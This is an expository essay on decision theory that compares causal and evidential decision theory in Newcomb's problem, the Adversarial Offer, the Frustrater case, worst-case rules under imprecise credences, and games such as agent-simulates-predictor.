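# Whether It Is Rational to Adopt a Simple Decision Rule to Defeat a Predictor

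## Background: predictors, two decision theories and what it means to switch rules

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when the results are uncertain. The usual advice is to consider what each act might lead to, how likely each result is and how much it is worth, and then to take the act that comes out best. An agent who does this is often predictable, and that can cost money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The day before, she put $3 into any box she expected the buyer to leave. A buyer who reasons about which box is likelier to hold the money will buy one of them. If the seller's forecasts are right three times in four, he loses 25 cents on average, while a buyer who never buys loses nothing.

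The seller is a predictor, meaning someone who forecasts the agent's choice better than chance and sets the payoffs by that forecast before the agent chooses. A simple rule, such as "never buy", determines what the agent does without comparing the options' expected values at the moment of choice. An agent switches when, because of a predictor, they adopt such a rule instead of weighing the options case by case. Philosophers disagree about whether switching can be rational, and much of that disagreement comes from an older one about what it means to weigh the options.

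### Credence and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). To find the expected value of an act, the agent lists the states the world might be in, multiplies the value of the act's outcome in each state by a credence in that state, and adds up the products. Buying a $1 ticket that pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected value of 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents.

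Problems arise when the states depend on the act. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student notices that she will have more fun if she doesn't study, whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it. She concludes that she should not study. This is a mistake because studying makes passing more likely, so she cannot treat "I will pass" as equally probable under both options. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) correct the mistake in different ways.

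EDT lets the probabilities vary with the act. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(s | A) · u(A, s)

where the sum runs over the states s, u(A, s) is the worth of doing A in state s, and P(s | A) is the agent's credence in s given that she does A. Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her with study and 5 without, and failing −8 with study and −2 without. Then studying has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study.

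CDT keeps the probabilities the same for every act, and instead restricts what may count as a state:

U(A) = Σ P(s) · u(A, s), for states s that the act cannot affect.

"I will pass" is no longer an admissible state, since studying affects whether it is true. The philosopher David Lewis proposed using hypotheses about what depends causally on what as the states instead. The student might consider three: she would pass either way (credence 0.2), she would pass only if she studied (0.7), or she would fail either way (0.1). Studying cannot change which of the three is true. Calculating expected utility over these hypotheses gives U = 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, the same figures EDT gave.

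That agreement is typical of everyday decisions, where an act is evidence for a good result because it helps to bring the result about. The theories can disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, as can happen when a predictor is involved. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published the first full statement of the causal view, described V as a measure of an act's value as news and U as a measure of its efficacy in getting what the agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats this distinction as central to the dispute.

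### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined her and put the million in the opaque box only if he predicted that she would one-box. She knows all of this except what he predicted.

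| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. By EDT,

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

and the agent should take one box. To apply CDT, write p for her credence that the million is already in the box. Nothing she does now can affect that, so p is the same in both lines:

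U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever p is, because each figure in the bottom row of the table is $1,000 more than the one above it. An act that does better than another in every state dominates it, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

The student also had a dominance argument, and hers was bad. The two-boxer's argument therefore works only if the forecast is independent of the choice in the relevant sense. The forecast is causally independent of the choice, which is all that a follower of CDT requires. But it is not probabilistically independent, because the choice is strong evidence of the forecast, so a follower of EDT will say that the two-boxer has repeated the student's error. In *Why Ain'cha Rich*, Lewis answered for the two-boxer that, whether or not the million is there,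 taking one box would leave him a thousand poorer than taking both. Schwarz adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would pay better. She would signal "both" whether the box were full or empty, so the agent can follow her advice without looking at the signal. One-boxers point out that most other people who have faced the choice left with a million if they took one box and a thousand if they took two.

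The predictor need not be anything like infallible for this conflict to arise. If he is right with probability R, one-boxing has the higher V when

R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

that is, when R is above 0.5005. An accuracy of 50.05% is hardly better than tossing a coin. The figure depends on the prizes, but not very sharply: as Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes, if the large prize is only ten times the small one the theories still part company above 55%. Nozick supposed that at 60% everybody would take both boxes. Neal doubts it, and anyone who accepts EDT ought to take one box at that level. Forecasts of modest quality are not hard to come by, either. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people by looking for patterns in their moves; by October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million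 rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

Two of the conditions that Neal sets out matter for any argument about switching. The first is that, in a proper Newcomb problem, nothing the agent knows, including how her own deliberation is going, should shift her credence that the forecast is correct given either act. The 0.9 in the calculation of V has to be her own credence that the forecast is right, given her choice, and this does not always match the predictor's general record. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle with a 99% record asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. She learns nothing more from her choice, so she should take both boxes according to EDT as well as CDT.

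The other condition is that the agent can think for as long as she likes after the predictor has filled the boxes. She is free, in the ordinary sense, to reach a different conclusion from the one she held when he examined her. Without this time to think, the theories need not conflict, since deliberation before the forecast might influence it.

### What makes a rule simple

People call a rule simple for at least three reasons. An agent who follows it may act the same way whatever new arguments or details turn up. The rule may also take little computation, or be easy for others to predict. "Never buy" is simple in all three senses, so it is easy to credit its success to the wrong one.

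How simple a rule is, how much it responds to the details of a case and how easy it is to predict can vary separately. Neal imagines a person who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. That is quick to work out and no argument about boxes can change the result, but a predictor who has not done the sum will have trouble forecasting it, and so will she until she adds up the digits. By contrast, a deterministic computer program that carries out the whole CDT calculation afresh for every offer needs a lot of computation and responds to every detail of the case. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who has the source code can still predict the program's choice perfectly.

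In the opening example, the buyer's rule protects him from the seller by making him insensitive to argument. He may well hear a good argument that one of the boxes must be worth more than a dollar, but he will still refuse to buy. Being easy to predict neither helps nor hurts him. If the seller foresees that he will refuse, she fills both boxes, and he leaves no worse off than when he arrived. In Newcomb's problem, however, a one-boxer needs to be predictable, because she gets the million only if the predictor foresees that she will take one box, and otherwise finds that box empty.

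### Ways to switch

An agent can adopt a simple rule in several ways, which differ in when she acts and in what keeps her following the rule afterwards.

She can bind herself before the prediction so that she cannot later depart from the rule. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses, is Odysseus, who had his companions tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes binding more exactly. An agent who can bind herself has an additional act available now, which takes her straight to the outcome of following the plan to its end and leaves no later choice at which she could go back on it.

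Binding of this kind is uncontroversial, even among followers of CDT. An agent who commits to one-boxing before the predictor examines her can cause him to put the million in the box, so by CDT she should make the commitment and pay for it if necessary. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about both bound and unbound agents, she expects $900,000 by binding herself to one-boxing and $101,000 by staying unbound and taking both boxes. She could pay anything less than $799,000 for the binding and still expect to gain.

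She can also plan without binding herself. She resolves today to take one box, and tomorrow only that resolution keeps her from taking the extra $1,000. If she keeps to it because she adopted it, even though taking both boxes now looks better to her, philosophers call her choice resolute. Meacham points out that a plan does little for an agent who always maximises expected utility. If the plan agrees with the theory, she would have done the same without it. If it conflicts, she will drop it when the time comes, and a competent predictor will foresee this. Planning therefore amounts to a switch only for someone prepared to let the plan override a later comparison of the options, and philosophers dispute whether a rational person would do so.

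Finally, she can change her method after the prediction but before she chooses. In Newcomb's problem, switching to one-boxing at this point cannot put anything in the opaque box, and according to CDT it gives up $1,000. With the seller's boxes, however, a buyer who adopts "never buy" at the last moment is as safe as one who has always followed it, since refusing costs nothing whatever the boxes contain. The purchase he refuses is a losing one according to EDT but a profitable one according to CDT.

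### Three questions about a switch

For any such change, it helps to ask separately whether acquiring the rule is rational, whether acting on it is rational, and whether acquiring it changes what the predictor does.

Many followers of CDT think it is rational to acquire the rule but irrational to act on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their view, a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, but one-boxing would still be irrational. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* illustrates this with a two-boxer called Rachel and a one-boxer called Irene. Rachel does not envy Irene's choice, but she would like to have had Irene's disposition when the predictor assessed her, and then to surprise everyone by taking both boxes. Others hold that if a way of deliberating is the best one to have, acting on it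 is rational, even when another act would have a better outcome. Gauthier and McClennen defend a view of this sort, under which Rachel's wish to have the disposition without acting on it makes much less sense.

Whether a switch changes what the predictor does is largely a factual matter that depends on how he makes his forecasts. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, models Newcomb's problem with a possible causal link from the agent's decision theory to the forecast, and asks how people would fare if a policy-maker could set the theory they follow. Suppose that making them follow CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-box forecast by Δ. The followers of CDT do better on average only if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one. With the usual prizes that ratio is 0.001, so even a very weak link that raises the probability by a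 tenth of a percentage point eliminates their advantage.

However, switching rules may have no effect on the prediction. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post about a rival to both CDT and EDT, describes a case in which Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor goes by nationality alone. An English agent who converts to one-boxing still finds the opaque box empty, and she gets nothing because she has given up the thousand dollars in the other box. If the predictor instead accurately simulated her reasoning as it is after the conversion, he would foresee that she takes one box and would put the million in it.

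## How a predictor profits from a causal reasoner, and which rules stop it

The buyer could protect his money from the seller with the two boxes by refusing to buy. But a buyer who follows CDT will buy a box because, under CDT, at least one box is worth more than its price, whatever he believes about the forecast.

### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this case the Adversarial Offer. The buyer may take one box or neither, but not both, so at least one box always contains $3. If the seller predicted that he would take the first box, only the second contains money. If she predicted that he would take neither, both do. Both agree that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and has no way to randomize his choice that she cannot predict.

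The seller's side of the calculation is short. Whichever box he buys, it holds $3 only if her forecast was wrong, so on each sale she makes an average of

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

and he loses the same amount.

If the buyer follows CDT, he does the sum differently. Nothing he does now can affect what she put in the boxes, so he values each box by his credence that it is full, without first supposing that he buys it. Write p₀ for his credence that she expected him to refuse, p₁ for his credence that she expected him to take the first box, and p₂ for the second. The three add up to 1. The first box is full unless she expected him to take it, so his credence that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For the second box it is p₀ + p₁. Together these make

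(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 cannot both be below 0.5. He must therefore think at least one of the boxes at least 50% likely to be full, and buying that box has an expected value of at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Refusing gains him nothing, so he buys. This argument doesn't depend on the seller's accuracy. Even if the buyer has watched her take money from a thousand followers of CDT, one of the boxes will still seem worth more than its price, as long as his credences add up to 1.

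The disagreement ends as soon as he has paid. He now knows which box he took, treats that as evidence about the forecast, and concludes, as he could have foreseen, that his box is probably empty and has an expected value of 75 cents.

With a prize of $3, the seller profits on average if she is right more than two-thirds of the time. A less accurate seller can still profit by lowering the prize. Since a follower of CDT will certainly buy one of the two boxes, she could predict which one correctly half the time by guessing. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, a prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) will tempt him to buy and still leave her a profit on average. For a seller who is right 55% of the time, the upper limit is about $2.22. This calculation doesn't show how well a real seller could predict a real person's choice.

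In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT usually wins less than a one-boxer but never loses money. In this case, he could have kept his money by walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that somebody has a motive to set up this case, whereas nobody would gain by offering strangers a million dollars.

### Paying to avoid the offer

A buyer who accepts the Adversarial Offer loses money on average, but one in four gains $2. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case so that the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and presents the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer he can pay 20 cents to cancel Tuesday's offer. She does not try to predict whether he will pay. The buyer knows all the rules, but he cannot commit on Monday to refusing the offer on Tuesday.

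On Monday he is not yet choosing whether to buy a box, so he forecasts that purchase as an outsider would. He knows that he follows CDT, so he expects to buy one of the boxes and expects that box to be empty three times in four. He therefore expects to lose $0.25 if he leaves Tuesday's offer in place and $0.20 if he pays to cancel it, so CDT recommends that he pay. He is then 20 cents poorer whatever is in the boxes, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. The seller could have asked for almost 25 cents, or for almost a dollar if her forecasts were perfect.

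A Dutch book is a set of offers that together guarantee the agent a loss, although each is acceptable to the agent when made. One might object that this scheme is not a proper Dutch book, because the seller knows her own forecast and a bookmaker should know no more than the victim. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a third party could make the forecast, fill the boxes and hand them over closed. The seller would then know no more about the contents than the buyer, and the scheme would still work.

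The order of the offers matters. If the seller sold the buyer a box first and then charged a small fee to take it back, a buyer who knew this was coming would expect to reverse the purchase and so would not make it. When the fee comes first, the buyer pays it because he foresees what he will do on Tuesday. Even a buyer who followed EDT on Monday, knowing that he would follow CDT on Tuesday, would pay the 20 cents. If he follows CDT on both days, his estimate of what a box is worth changes only because the purchase has become his present choice on Tuesday, since nothing happens to the boxes in between. A version of CDT that settled the whole plan on Monday would save him the 20 cents, but it would still have him buy a box if the Adversarial Offer came alone.

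### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe a similar case in which the agent pays nothing. She may take box A, box B or an envelope holding $40. The boxes hold $100 between them, divided by a reliable predictor called the Frustrater. If he expected her to take A, he put all $100 in B. If he expected her to take B, he put it all in A. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

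| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Takes B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Takes the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

In every column the amounts for A and B add up to $100. Their expected values by CDT must therefore also add up to $100, whatever credences she has about the forecast, and at least one of them must be $50 or more. The envelope is worth $40, so CDT never recommends it. Yet people who take a box will nearly always find it empty, while people who take the envelope get $40 every time. (She cannot escape by tossing a coin, because the Frustrater is good at detecting this and punishes it severely.)

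Spencer and Wells also give an everyday version. A commuter can get home by either of two highways or by ferry. Each day one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but she does not know which is which. She believes that other commuters think as she does, so whichever highway she picks is likely to be the crowded one. CDT may still rank one of the highways above the ferry, but the ferry seems the sensible choice.

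Both authors are two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, but they do not think consistency requires them to take a box here. A two-boxer can explain the wealth of one-boxers by saying they were offered more. That explanation does not work in the Frustrater's room, which always contains $140 in total, whoever is choosing.

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, adds a first stage that resembles the seller's offer on Monday. The agent can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and face the Frustrater. If she knows that she follows CDT and thinks the Frustrater almost infallible, she expects to leave Room 2 with about nothing. Even with a much less reliable Frustrater, Room 2 may look worse than $35. Suppose her credence is 0.4 that A holds the $100, 0.4 that B does, and 0.2 that they share it, and that in either of the first two cases she expects to pick the full box one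 time in five. Then Room 2 is worth

0.4 × $20 + 0.4 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26

and she takes the $35, although Room 2 contains an envelope with $40 in it that she is free to pick up. Spencer does not think this preference foolish, given how she would choose in Room 2. The mistake is to be disposed to choose that way, since a rational agent should not need protection from her own future choices.

### "Never buy" and the argument for breaking it

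A buyer who follows the rule "never buy" breaks even in both versions of the seller's scheme, and the corresponding rule for the Frustrater, "take the envelope", yields $40 each time. Whether the buyer should pay 20 cents on Monday to remove the seller's offer depends partly on how much he trusts himself to follow the rule. If he thinks he will give in and buy a box with probability q, leaving the offer in place costs him an average of q × $0.25, so paying makes sense only if q is above 0.8.

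The difficulty comes when he looks at the boxes. Suppose he is sure that he will refuse, and that when the seller is wrong about him she is equally likely to have expected him to take either box. Then p₀ is 0.75, and p₁ and p₂ are 0.125 each. Each box is full with probability 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875, and he should expect it to contain

0.875 × $3 = $2.625.

After the $1 price, breaking the rule now has an expected value of $1.625 by CDT, more than three times the theory's minimum of 50 cents. The value is higher because it depends on 1 + p₀, which rises with his confidence that the seller expected a refusal. The temptation is therefore greatest for the person who keeps the rule most reliably. It also grows with the seller's accuracy. If she is right with probability R, he should expect to find $1.50 × (1 + R) in each box.

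The forum comment *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?* asks whether a follower of CDT should buy when the seller has foreseen a refusal and filled both boxes. Someone facing two full boxes would gain $2 by buying one, and three in four people who refuse are in that position. But if this argument can persuade someone to buy, the seller probably predicted that it would. If she is right about 75% of those who buy, as the case stipulates, people who break the rule for this reason lose 25 cents on average, like other buyers. A follower of EDT avoids the problem because, however sure he was that he would refuse, he judges that a box is probably empty if he buys it.

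Oesterheld and Conitzer note that none of the three acts is ratifiable, meaning that none still looks best by CDT once the agent is sure of choosing it. A buyer who is sure that he will take the first box should expect to find 75 cents in it and $2.625 in the second, so he would rather have the second. Likewise, a buyer who is sure that he will take the second box would rather have the first. Refusing fails for the reason just given.

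Schwarz defends CDT in *More troublesome sequential choices*. The 50 cents is calculated from the buyer's credences before he began to deliberate. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, a chosen act must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice. No act here does, so CDT does not recommend buying. The buyer should stay undecided, and he will even profit if the seller cannot foresee how his indecision ends. If she can, Schwarz finds it intuitive that refusing is better than buying, but he also takes seriously the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the three acts. Paying the 20 cents would then be reasonable for somebody who expects to do something silly on Tuesday. This answers the charge that CDT recommends a loss, but it does not give the buyer a reason to refuse, which he needs if the seller can foresee how his indecision ends.

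An agent may also learn to refuse by trial and error. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers a program that repeatedly chooses between a sure reward of ½ and an option worth 1 if the program chooses the sure reward and 0 otherwise. A program that knew everything, including its own choice, could not choose consistently, because it would always prefer the option it was not going to take.

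Their learner avoids the contradiction because it does not have to say what an untaken option would have yielded. It considers hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward. In the long run, its own estimates of its rewards must not be higher on average than the rewards it receives. If a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding the learner's own estimate, the learner must keep testing that hypothesis, and may continue to reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promised ones. "Take the sure reward and expect ½" is correct every time, so after some point the learner's estimate can no longer be below ½. Since the learner may not overestimate, it must also earn ½ on average, which it can do only by taking the sure reward in nearly every round. "Take the other option and expect 1" earns 0 each time the learner tries it.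 The argument from the $2.625 does not apply to such a learner, because the full boxes are the ones it did not buy. However, the learner gives up some reward when it tests hypotheses, and the result applies to a long series of offers, not to a buyer who meets the seller once.

### Judging each option by its worst case

"Never buy" protects the buyer by having him disregard his estimates. Another approach keeps CDT's way of calculating but denies that he should rely on a single probability assignment. He knows how often the seller is right, but he may have no good grounds for any particular values of p₀, p₁ and p₂. The theory of imprecise probabilities therefore represents his beliefs with a set of probability assignments. The worst-case rule calculates each option's expected value under every assignment in the set and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. According to *On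 the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the rule follows from natural axioms about preferences. The buyer still compares expected values whenever he chooses, so this is not a simple rule like "never buy".

Suppose the buyer's set contains one assignment that gives probability 0.75 to the seller having predicted he would take the first box (p₁ = 0.75), and another that gives the same probability for the second box (p₂ = 0.75). Under the first, the first box is full with probability 0.25, so buying it is worth −$0.25. Under the second, the same is true of the second box. The lowest value of each purchase is therefore −$0.25 or less, while refusing is worth zero, so he refuses. In Newcomb's problem, the rule still recommends taking both boxes, which is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under every assignment, so its lowest value is also $1,000 higher. Oesterheld and Conitzer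 mention the rule because it changes CDT so that the buyer refuses the seller's offer but still two-boxes.

The protection depends on how wide the set of assignments is. A box scores below zero only if some assignment gives it less than a one-in-three chance of being full. If the buyer's credence that each box is full ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case for either box is a gain of 20 cents (0.4 × $3 − $1), so he buys.

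Borchert (2023) argues for a wide set of credences in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*. Evidence can support an exact conditional credence without supporting an exact unconditional one. Suppose a box contains an unknown number of coloured balls, exactly three of them blue, and one of the blue balls has a red spot. If you draw a blue ball, the chance that it is spotted is one in three. But you can't tell how likely you are to draw a spotted ball of any colour. Borchert thinks the agent facing the Frustrater is in a similar position. She knows how reliable the forecast is, given her choice, but her evidence does not support any exact credence about where the money is. CDT then cannot assign a value to either box, so it does not imply that taking the envelope is irrational.

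Borchert argues that the envelope is not necessarily a bad choice just because, for every assignment of credences, some box beats it. Suppose someone must choose between a sure $10, a bet that pays $11 in one state and nothing in the other, and a second bet that pays the reverse. In each state one of the bets beats the sure $10, but someone who has little idea which state is actual would be right to take the $10.

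Imprecise credences are not enough by themselves. Isaac Levi's well-known rule permits an act if it has the highest expected value under at least one assignment in the set. Borchert notes that the envelope never meets this condition, and by the same reasoning neither does refusing both of the seller's boxes. The worst-case rule can recommend the envelope because its score is always $40, while a box's score may be as low as zero.

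The worst-case rule also does well in a case that Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, designed to be difficult for anyone who wants to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope from the Frustrater. The two frustrated boxes now share $200, and the envelope still holds $40. As a fourth option, the agent can pay $20 for the envelope. If a second predictor expected her to pay, he added $40 to the envelope and $40 to each box. Borchert and Spencer argue that somebody with both intuitions should take the envelope without paying. CDT recommends a box, EDT recommends paying, and no weighted average of the two theories' values ranks the free envelope first. Two recent theories that accommodate both intuitions in the original cases also fail here. The worst-case rule recommends the free envelope if the set of assignments is wide enough, because the lowest values are $40 for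 the free envelope, $20 for paying and nothing for either box.

The rule has drawbacks. It makes the buyer refuse each box at $1, even though he would gladly buy both for $2 because he knows at least one contains $3. Some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept one of two such complementary bets, but others deny this for agents with imprecise credences. Borchert also concedes that the rule can lead people to turn down new information in a way that seems wrong.

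A more serious problem is that the $2.625 can reappear. Suppose the buyer realizes that he will refuse because he follows the worst-case rule. If the seller correctly predicts 75% of refusals, p₀ is 0.75, and p₁ and p₂ are each at most 0.25. Each box is then full with probability at least 0.75. Even in the worst case, a purchase is worth 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25, so the rule recommends buying.

Borchert would reject this reasoning on the grounds that people should not treat the likelihood that they will do something as a reason for or against doing it. A deliberating agent therefore should not derive credences about the boxes from a forecast of their own choice. This is plausible when the forecast comes out of the deliberation itself. It is less plausible for a buyer who has refused the same seller for years and has seen her open the boxes afterwards, with both full three times in four. He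 has ordinary and quite specific evidence about what she puts in them. If he uses the worst-case rule, he will now buy, whereas a buyer who follows "never buy" will keep refusing.

Risk aversion has the same problem. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) keeps single credences and applies Lara Buchak's theory of risk. Under that theory, an agent starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function is the square of the probability, and the agent has credences of 0.5 that the Frustrater expected her to take the envelope and 0.25 for each box, she values each box at $31.25. She therefore takes the envelope, which is worth $40. In the Adversarial Offer, the same weighting values a box that is full with probability p at −$1 + $3 × p², which is positive if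 p is above about 0.58. The buyer refuses when p is 0.5 for both boxes, but when he is sure of refusing, p is 0.875 and a purchase is worth about $1.30. Only a buyer who gave no weight to anything but the worst outcome would refuse regardless, and he would also refuse nearly every other purchase that could turn out badly.

### Experiments with worst-case learners

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built and tested programs that judge each option by its worst case. The programs are based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent averages over the possibilities it can assign probabilities to and considers only the worst of the rest.

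One experiment used Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The program chose how often to one-box, and a predictor read that policy and filled the opaque box accordingly. The experimenters varied the predictor's accuracy from 50% to 100% and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes at each level. The program one-boxed above 55% accuracy and two-boxed below it. EDT's recommendation also changes at 55% when the large prize is ten times the small one.

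The causal worst-case rule, by contrast, takes both boxes at every level of accuracy. The program behaves differently because, in its model of the problem, the chance that the opaque box is full varies with the policy being evaluated. The model also specified all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which left no unknown possibilities for a worst-case rule to apply to. The result therefore does not show that caution leads to one-boxing. Aryal and colleagues do not report a trial of the Adversarial Offer. A program with the same kind of model would value either purchase at −$0.25 and refuse to buy, without needing the worst-case rule.

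The other experiments involve no predictor and show more about the drawbacks of caution. In one, a program repeatedly chose between two levers that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The experiment compared a worst-case program, which used no prior probability of being in a risky world, with a program that maximised expected value from a stated prior. When 99% of worlds were risky but the expected-value program started from a probability of only 1%, its catastrophe rate was 65%, against 4% for the worst-case program. Its median shortfall from the best possible policy was about 610, against 9.6. When it started from the correct 99%, the two programs did equally well. When only 1% of worlds were risky and the expected-value program started from that figure, its median shortfall was 0.4, against 39.6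 for the worst-case program.

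## How a simple agent can beat a stronger predictor, and when the tactic defeats itself

Against the seller, "never buy" can at most keep the buyer from losing money. In some other games, a person with a simple rule can gain more than an opponent who is far better at forecasting. She succeeds because the opponent adjusts to her, so the same rule can ruin her against someone who won't adjust.

### The number game

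*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. One player is a human, and the other is a program that can simulate her completely. She doesn't know how the program works, but she has heard that it predicts people very well. She writes 9, reasoning that the program will foresee this and write 1, because $1 is then the most it can get. The program does write 1, so she gets $9 and the program gets $1, even though it is the better predictor.

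Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Vladimir Slepnev. A participant in the forum thread *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* believes they invented it themselves, and could not find it in the post that Soares and Fallenstein cite.

Nine is the most she can safely ask for. If she wrote 10, the program would get nothing whatever it wrote, so 0 would be no better than any other answer. Commenters on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* point out that she predicts the program's answer correctly too. The program has to simulate her, while she only needs to know that it will predict her number and take what is left. The important difference is that only the program's number depends on the other player's.

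The same commenters compare the game to Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who will certainly not swerve beats any opponent who can foresee this and wants to live, even an omniscient one. So does a rock resting on the accelerator. One commenter correctly objects that a rock has no preferences and so cannot win anything, but the example still shows that the tactic requires no intelligence, only fixed behaviour that the other driver learns about in time.

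The tactic can work even if the opponent's foresight is imperfect. In a smaller version of the game, the numbers may add up to at most 3 and each player writes 1 or 2. Writing 1 earns $1 for certain. Writing 2 earns $2 if the opponent foresees it and writes 1, and otherwise nothing. If the opponent foresees it with probability p, writing 2 is worth $2p on average, which is better than $1 when p is above 0.5. In the original game, suppose that an opponent who fails to foresee a 9 writes 5. Then writing 9 is worth $9p on average and writing 5 is worth $5, so 9 is better when p is above 5/9, or about 56%. She therefore needs an opponent who is at least fairly good at predicting her, and writing 9 earns her nothing against one who cannot predict her at all.

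### An agent that can work out the forecast

Newcomb's problem has a version in which the agent suffers in the same way from being the better predictor. Gary Drescher proposed it in April 2010, distilling it from cases that Wei Dai and others had discussed, and Slepnev (2011) presented it in *Example decision theory problem*. Its name is "agent simulates predictor". The agent has so much computing power that she can run through the predictor's reasoning and find out what he forecast. He cannot run through all of hers, but he can reason about it in general terms:

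1. He knows that she will work out his forecast before she chooses.
2. He knows that, once she has it, she will treat it as a settled fact.
3. Whatever the settled fact is, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. He therefore expects her to take both and leaves the opaque box empty.
4. She works out his forecast, learns that the opaque box is empty, and takes both boxes for $1,000.

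An agent who takes one box without calculating anything gets the million, because the predictor can easily see that nothing will change her mind.

The predictor in Slepnev's post is right, since he expects the agent to two-box and she does, though some readers thought the problem contradicts itself by making him both right and wrong. Her calculation is also correct. She would have taken both boxes even if she had found the opaque one full, so a forecast of one-boxing could not have come true. EDT does not help her, because it also tells her to take both boxes. Like the philosophy student who could work out that her opaque box was empty, she has nothing left to learn from her choice.

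Computing power is not necessarily what hurts her. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal models in which both the agent and the predictor are programs that search for mathematical proofs. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its choices yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and finally $0. It makes the first choice for which it finds such a proof. The models use two sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic (a basic theory of the whole numbers) and ZFC (the much stronger set theory that most mathematicians take as their foundation). ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ZFC is sound.

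In the first model, the agent uses ZFC but considers only proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor uses Peano arithmetic and can search for as long as he needs. Because the agent can prove that the predictor's axioms are sound, it can also prove that it takes one box exactly when he proves that it will. It can therefore prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and it finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box. The predictor eventually finds a step-by-step record of the agent's whole computation, so he foresees the choice and fills the box.

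The second model swaps the two methods. The agent can now search without limit and reproduce everything the predictor does, but it cannot prove that his axioms are sound, so it has no proof that his forecast will match its choice. If the box is full, it proves that taking both yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the best it can prove is that taking both yields $1,000. It takes both in either case, and the predictor, who can prove this in advance, leaves the box empty. One could defend the choice by pointing out that the agent has no proof that the predictor's axioms are even consistent. Still, in these models the agent that gets the million has less computing power and more reason to trust the forecast.

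### Making a decision easy to read

A predictor may also be able to simulate the agent, but only for a limited time. Suppose he runs the agent's program for N steps and expects it to take both boxes if it has not finished by then. "Always take one box" finishes at once and gets the million. A program that reasons its way to one-boxing also gets the million if it finishes within N steps.

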